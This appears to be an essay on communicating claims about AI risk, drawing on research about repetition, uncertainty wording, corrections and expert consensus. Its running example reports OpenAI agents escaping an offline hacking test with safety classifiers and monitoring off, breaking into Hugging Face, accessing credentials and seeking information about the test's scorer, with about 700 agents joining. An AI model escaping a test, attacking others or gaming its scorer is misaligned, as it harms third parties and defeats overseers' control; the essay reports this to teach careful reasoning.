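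A month later, Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, reported three experiments that instead gave cautious support to the idea that ease comes first. The support was clearest in the last experiment, which had 240 people and the largest rewards for correct answers. But they couldn't rule out the rival model once it allowed for different knowledge of true and false statements. Firm knowledge probably gives some protection, but how much is still uncertain.

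Whichever model is right, knowing a relevant fact greatly helps people judge a claim. In another experiment in the 2025 paper, 126 students in Germany saw either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one before each statement. For example, before a statement about which aircraft has no engine, the helpful fact was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The students were far better at telling true from false after a helpful fact (*d* = 4.13) than after an irrelevant one (*d* = 2.21), although repetition had about the same effect in both cases. The helpful facts nearly gave the answer away, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary search would help. It still suggests that someone unsure about a claim should look up one relevant fact before trying to correct for how often they have heard the claim.

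Readers and listeners can check claims about what AI agents have done against facts, but there may be no such facts to find for claims about what agents will do in ten years.

### Training people to spot manipulation

Schmidt and Heck suggest that if ease does override knowledge, warnings and "inoculation" may help more than teaching people facts. Inoculation shows people a weak example of a misleading technique and explains how it works, so they recognise it later. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices, including in a field experiment with about 22,600 YouTube users. When tested within a day, users who had seen a video were about five percentage points better at identifying the technique.

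People can learn to spot a technique without getting better at telling true from false. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on two inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, which is also the problem with general suspicion. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues published a more encouraging meta-analysis of 33 experiments, which found that inoculation improved discernment without making people doubt everything. It covers more evidence than the earlier reanalysis, but some of its authors helped to develop inoculation, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

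People on both sides of the AI debate use emotional language and false choices, which further limits what inoculation can do. A listener can find the fault in "ban AI or die", which leaves out every policy in between, without learning whether AI is dangerous.

### One sentence, taken apart

Claims like this invented one are common on social media: "AI agents keep breaking out of their tests and attacking companies, and the labs can't stop them." A reader can ask "Is that true?" before reading on or sharing it.

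The next step is to restate it plainly. "Keep" means that this has happened more than once, and "can't" means that AI companies lack the ability to prevent it, which is a stronger claim than that they failed to. The sentence therefore has three parts. For each, the reader can ask what they would expect to see if it were false, compare that with what is known, and settle on a rough probability:

| Part of the sentence | What to expect if it is false | What is known | Probability |
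|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have broken out of a test and attacked a company | The supposed victim finds no intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the break-in | 99% |
| This has happened more than once | Other companies check their records and find nothing similar | Anthropic disclosed three incidents, though they may differ in kind | 85% |
| AI companies can't stop it | Monitoring catches the agents when a company uses it | OpenAI found that monitoring it hadn't applied would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in | 20% |

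The percentages are one reader's judgments, and another reader could defend different ones.

Before settling on these answers, the reader should check where the evidence comes from. Most articles about the Hugging Face break-in relied on OpenAI's announcement, so they provide little independent confirmation. Hugging Face had its own records, which makes the first part secure. The evidence against the third part comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. An alarm also doesn't necessarily stop an attack. These are reasons to answer 20 per cent rather than 5.

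The whole sentence can't be more probable than its least probable part, so this reader should give it at most 20 per cent. It can't be less than 4 per cent either, because the chances that each part is false (1, 15 and 80 per cent) add up to 96. These limits hold however the parts are related, so the reader avoids the mistake of multiplying the probabilities as if the parts were independent. The reader should reject the sentence as worded but keep the first two parts, which are alarming enough, rather than simply mark the whole sentence "false".

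Of these steps, asking at once whether a claim is true has the most direct experimental support, though the experiments used trivia, advertisements and headlines. Imagining that a claim is false resembles a method that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested in 1984. They asked students to consider whether they would have judged a study of the death penalty the same way if it had found the opposite. This reduced the students' bias towards studies that agreed with their views, while telling them to be fair did not.

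Forecasting tournaments provide indirect support for writing down probabilities. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, but the training covered several techniques, so the gain can't be credited specifically to writing down probabilities.

The case for splitting a sentence into parts and tracing reports to a common source rests mainly on reasoning. Pillai and Fazio's participants gave no extra weight to a claim from three people, so readers probably won't count independent sources unless something prompts them to. Lessons in checking what other websites say about a source have improved students' judgments, but noticing that five articles share one source is a different skill. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on claims about AI.

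Readers will also be tempted to use this test only on claims they dislike. Those who disagreed with the sentence above can try it on one they may agree with, such as "AI agents only do what people tell them to." If that were true, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had instructions to do so, but they had none.

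## What speakers and writers can do

Someone who has checked a claim about AI agents still has to get other people to understand and remember it. Far more people will take in "AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company" than will read the technical reports behind it, but they would remember the sentence just as easily if it were false. If careful speakers avoid such sentences, most people will hear about AI agents only from careless speakers.

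### When a good phrase is fair

Augustine addressed this problem in *On Christian Teaching* in the early fifth century. He argued that rhetoric can serve truth or falsehood, so it would be absurd for liars to speak briefly, clearly and plausibly while honest people bored their listeners. On this view, anyone telling the truth may use whatever wording persuades.

In practice, that gives permission to everyone who believes they are telling the truth. Ng and Yudkowsky apparently both believed it, and their good phrases didn't help listeners choose between them. It also makes gaps in an argument easy to excuse. Engagious recommends a story that moves from present problems, such as job losses and data centres, to the Hugging Face break-in and then to future catastrophes. A campaigner may sincerely believe every part of it, but job losses are not evidence that a catastrophe is coming, and listeners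 absorbed in the story may not notice.

John Locke took nearly the opposite view in 1690, writing that figures of speech are "perfect cheats" when people want information rather than entertainment. A strict follower of Locke would give up slogans about AI, but then headline writers would supply them. Locke made an exception for "order and clearness", which make a text easier to process, so he did not object to fluency itself.

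A compromise is to use a memorable phrase only alongside the evidence for it. The best objection is that people will see the phrase without the evidence. Many more people have seen the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than have read the book, and the title leaves out the condition that the AI is built with methods like today's. The phrase must therefore also be accurate for someone who reads nothing else. A writer could meet this standard by saying "AI agents have broken out of a test" instead of "AI agents are out of control."

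With that addition, the compromise is the most defensible of these positions, and it probably reduces persuasiveness only slightly. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, metaphors had an average advantage of only *r* = 0.07 over literal wording, and intense language had an advantage of 0.02 over mild language. The advantage was 0.19 for strong arguments over weak ones and 0.23 for more evidence over less.

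Only two of the 30 choices reviewed worked consistently enough that the next study should also find an effect. One was giving more evidence. The other was a sales trick in which the seller confuses the customer, for instance by stating a price in pennies, and then quickly adds that it's a bargain. Unlike evidence, the trick gives the customer no reason to buy. But evidence can mislead too, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that long lists of claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were true.

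### Numbers beside the words

A speaker who calls an AI disaster "unlikely" may mean one chance in three or one in a thousand. Official definitions of such words also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means a chance of 60 to 90 per cent to NATO, 66 to 90 per cent to the European Food Safety Authority and 66 to 100 per cent to the UN's climate panel. For US intelligence agencies, it means 55 to 80 per cent.

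People also change what they mean by a probability word depending on the danger it describes. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, perhaps because even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is high. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "likely" could also mean a chance of 50 per cent or less. Patients also make large errors when they interpret such words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent for those who read the equivalent number.

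Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested a remedy on 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports such as "The overall situation in Afghanistan will very likely continue to deteriorate". Participants wrote down the range of probabilities they thought was intended. With words alone, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 per cent on average. When the official range appeared in brackets after the word, the overlap rose to 66 per cent. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39 per cent, and fewer than half of those given the link clicked on it. Writers should therefore put the number in the sentence rather than in a note.

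Putting the number first may be better still. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely" tended to think of outcomes that would hardly ever happen, even when "20% chance" followed in brackets. With "20% chance [unlikely]", they erred about equally in both directions.

Words can also favour one side without changing the probability. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, explain that "a small probability" makes people think of the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening. An alarmist and a dismissive speaker could truthfully use these phrases for the same 10 per cent chance of a serious attack by AI agents. A fairer sentence gives both figures: "There is a 10 per cent chance that it will happen and a 90 per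 cent chance that it won't."

Dhami and Mandel also note that people who give forecasts tend to prefer words, while those who receive them usually prefer numbers, especially for important decisions. Forecasters may prefer words partly because vague ones, such as Amodei's "could be capable", help them keep their credibility after a mistake.

Speakers and writers can give AI risk as a numerical range and explain that it is a personal judgment. Many people dislike putting numbers on AI risk because nobody can calculate them, and "10 per cent" may sound like a measurement. But "unlikely" is also an estimate, and it leaves readers to guess what probability the writer has in mind. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warns that numbers make some readers switch off, so a writer might use few figures and phrase them as "one in ten".

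### Admitting uncertainty

Speakers may worry that giving a range will make them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

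Across the experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by *d* = 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because an uncertain figure deserves less trust than an exact one. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted immigration figures, but not how they reacted to a range. The range also did no detectable harm when 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article about unemployment.

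Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about COVID-19. Their second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is closer to the debate about AI because it included a forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also read the range, from 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. But it didn't increase trust either, so speakers should admit uncertainty because it exists, not to seem honest. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered general trust in scientists.

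These results may not carry over to estimates of existential risk. The ranges for unemployment and deaths came from surveys and statistical models, while a range for an AI takeover comes mostly from judgment and may be much wider. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or halving the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers might treat "1 to 50 per cent" much like "9 to 11 per cent" unless the writer explains how little the wider range rules out.

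The experiments also tested only uncertainty about a number, not doubt about the evidence behind it. For AI, doubt about the evidence is often more important, so a writer who cites OpenAI's tests of its own models should say that OpenAI ran them.

### Answering the other side

A two-sided message mentions arguments against its own conclusion. O'Keefe and Hoeken report that across 107 studies, two-sided messages were on average about as persuasive as one-sided messages (*r* = −0.002). But that average combines two opposite effects. In the 1999 meta-analysis that supplied the figures, O'Keefe found that outside advertising, messages that answered the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that mentioned the arguments without answering them were less persuasive and no more credible.

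The first poll by AI Impacts, which left its counterarguments unanswered, fits this pattern. Speakers and writers can therefore state the best objection and then reply to it.

Mentioning opposing evidence doesn't always make a message more persuasive. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Some read a message that stated the scientific consensus that homeopathy works no better than a placebo and also mentioned individual studies that seem to support the treatment. They were no more likely to change their minds than people who read only about the consensus.

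An honest speaker has to include any objection that has no good answer, and claim less because of it, whereas a speaker who thinks only about persuasion will leave it out to keep the message strong. For example, someone arguing that monitoring will contain AI agents has to address the fact that OpenAI didn't apply its monitoring to the test that went wrong. If the best reply is "companies will be more careful from now on", the speaker should sound less sure.

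### Correcting a false claim

Repetition makes claims seem truer, so a correction that repeats a false claim might strengthen belief in it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a different kind of backfire. Conservatives in their research became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Many writers concluded that corrections were dangerous.

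Later research has mostly failed to find either kind. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues looked for it where it seemed most likely, by correcting false claims that people had never heard. When they tested the 1,718 participants a week later, they found little evidence that the corrections had spread the claims. An earlier experiment by Ecker and colleagues found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim, perhaps because readers could tell which claim was being corrected.

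A more serious problem is that corrections only partly remove false beliefs. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that corrections had a large effect (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33), but that much of the false belief remained afterwards (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06). More remained when people had thought of their own reasons for believing the claim.

A correction should therefore begin with what is true, state the false claim once, and explain what happened instead. For the Hugging Face incident, it might read: "Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the automatic scorer. Early reports said the agents were stealing the answers, but they had already found a way to work those out." This replaces the old motive with a new one, whereas "the agents were not stealing the answers" would leave readers wondering why the agents attacked.

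### Saying what experts think

Consensus messages, which tell people that most experts agree, seem to work partly by improving people's opinion of the experts. In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment on climate change with 2,545 people, the perceived credibility of climate scientists accounted for up to about 40 per cent of the message's effect. But the effect on people's own views can be small. In an experiment across 27 countries, a consensus message on climate change improved people's estimates of how many scientists agree (*d* = 0.47), but raised their own belief in climate change by only about 0.06 to 0.10.

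*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments with messages about scientific consensus on AI. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, and this perception was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope, and greater support for AI research. However, the effects on support were indirect. Because the experiments concerned beneficial uses of AI, they also don't show that telling people about expert agreement would change their beliefs about AI's dangers.

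Such a message might also be weaker for AI than for climate change. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which AI scientists ranked lowest among the groups compared, mainly because people worried about the unintended consequences of their work.

A bigger difficulty is that AI experts don't agree very much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. The 'weapons and cyberattacks' category came top, but only 27 per cent of the experts chose it. If everyone had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. "Experts' top concern is cyberattacks" is therefore true but misleading, since nearly three-quarters of them didn't choose that category.

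Claims about extinction need the same care. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear such outcomes. If others declined for the same reason, the figure is too high.

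"Experts warn that AI could wipe us out" is easy to remember, but it leaves out how many experts and how large a chance. An accurate sentence would be harder to remember: "Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance at 5 per cent or more, though some critics refused to take part."

### Two passages rewritten

Both of these short passages are invented, but they resemble many real ones. The first is dismissive:

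> AI agents are software, and software follows instructions. One company botched a hacking test, and nobody got hurt. There's no reason to worry.

Rewritten with a number, a range and an answered objection, it might read:

> I think there is about a 15 per cent chance (my range is 5 to 30) that, by the end of 2027, a company will confirm that an AI agent in an everyday product broke into another company without instructions to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without such instructions in July 2026, but they were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers off. OpenAI later found that this behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold in ChatGPT's ordinary setup. That figure is the company's own, and if outside testers found a much smaller drop, I would raise my estimate above 30 per cent.

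The second passage is alarmist:

> AI agents are escaping, lying and attacking companies, and the labs have lost control. Today it's a website. Tomorrow it's the power grid.

It might become:

> OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The known damage was small. I think there is about a 30 per cent chance (my range is 10 to 50) that, by the end of 2028, agents will shut down a public service, such as a hospital's computers or a city's electricity, for at least a day without being told to. Monitoring could prevent this. OpenAI's monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to the test, and other companies may make the same mistake. I would lower my estimate to below 10 per cent if independent inspectors found good monitoring on every large test for a year.

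| Passage | What it now asserts | Confidence | What would change its author's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | No company will confirm such a break-in by an everyday product by the end of 2027 | 85% | Outside tests that find a much smaller drop than OpenAI did |
| Alarmist | Agents may shut down a public service for a day or more by the end of 2028 | 30% | A year of inspections that find good monitoring on every large test |

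Both the writers and their percentages are invented, and the evidence would support other percentages. But the rewriting changes the claims as well as the tone. The alarmist now thinks the disaster probably won't happen by the end of 2028, which nobody could have guessed from "Tomorrow it's the power grid." The original passages contradict each other, but one person could hold both of the new views because they concern different systems, dates and kinds of harm. Anyone who still wants to argue can question OpenAI's hundredfold figure, which somebody could test.

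One outcome wouldn't settle who was the better forecaster, but after fifty forecasts of this kind, readers could begin to tell.

The new passages are several times as long as the old ones, and most people will never read them, so each author also needs a short version that is accurate on its own. The dismissive one might say, "By OpenAI's own count, agents attack far less often in their everyday setup." The alarmist might say, "AI agents broke out of a test that lacked the company's usual monitoring." Neither is as catchy as the original, and nobody has tested how much persuasive power they lose.

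### A short form for reporting incidents

Journalists and companies often have to describe an incident before anyone fully understands it. The form below is an untested proposal based on the evidence on wording, uncertainty and corrections. It is meant for short public accounts, not as a substitute for a technical investigation.

| Heading | What to write | Example: the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
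| What was observed | Actions that records or the victim can confirm | OpenAI's agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face, and accessed several credentials and a small set of internal data |
| Test conditions | The task, the agents' permissions, and which safeguards were on | A hacking test that was supposed to run offline, with safety classifiers off and without OpenAI's existing monitoring |
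| How often | The number of incidents and of comparable runs | One break-in, which about 700 agents joined; a rate would also need the number of comparable runs |
| What is inferred | Causes and motives, with the evidence and a probability | Most of the attackers wanted information about the scorer (about 90 per cent, judging from what they wrote as they worked) |
| What is unknown | Whatever could change the conclusion | Whether outside testers would confirm that the behaviour is much rarer in everyday products |

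The form separates what happened from why it happened. In July 2026, "the agents were after the test answers" would have gone under "inferred", and a later correction would have changed that entry without casting doubt on the break-in. The form would also have helped with the 2023 story about a drone that killed its operator, because a reporter with nothing to write under "test conditions" would have had good reason to call the Air Force before publishing.

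"How often" is the easiest heading to misuse. Suppose a company reports no break-ins in *n* test runs. If the true chance of a break-in per run is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a product that carries out a million similar tasks a day would cause about 3,000 break-ins daily.

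The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but the agents at Hugging Face exchanged messages, so their runs were not independent. The 700 agents that joined the attack are much closer to one incident than to 700. A headline citing 700 agents would be accurate and easy to remember, but it would mislead readers about how often such attacks happen.
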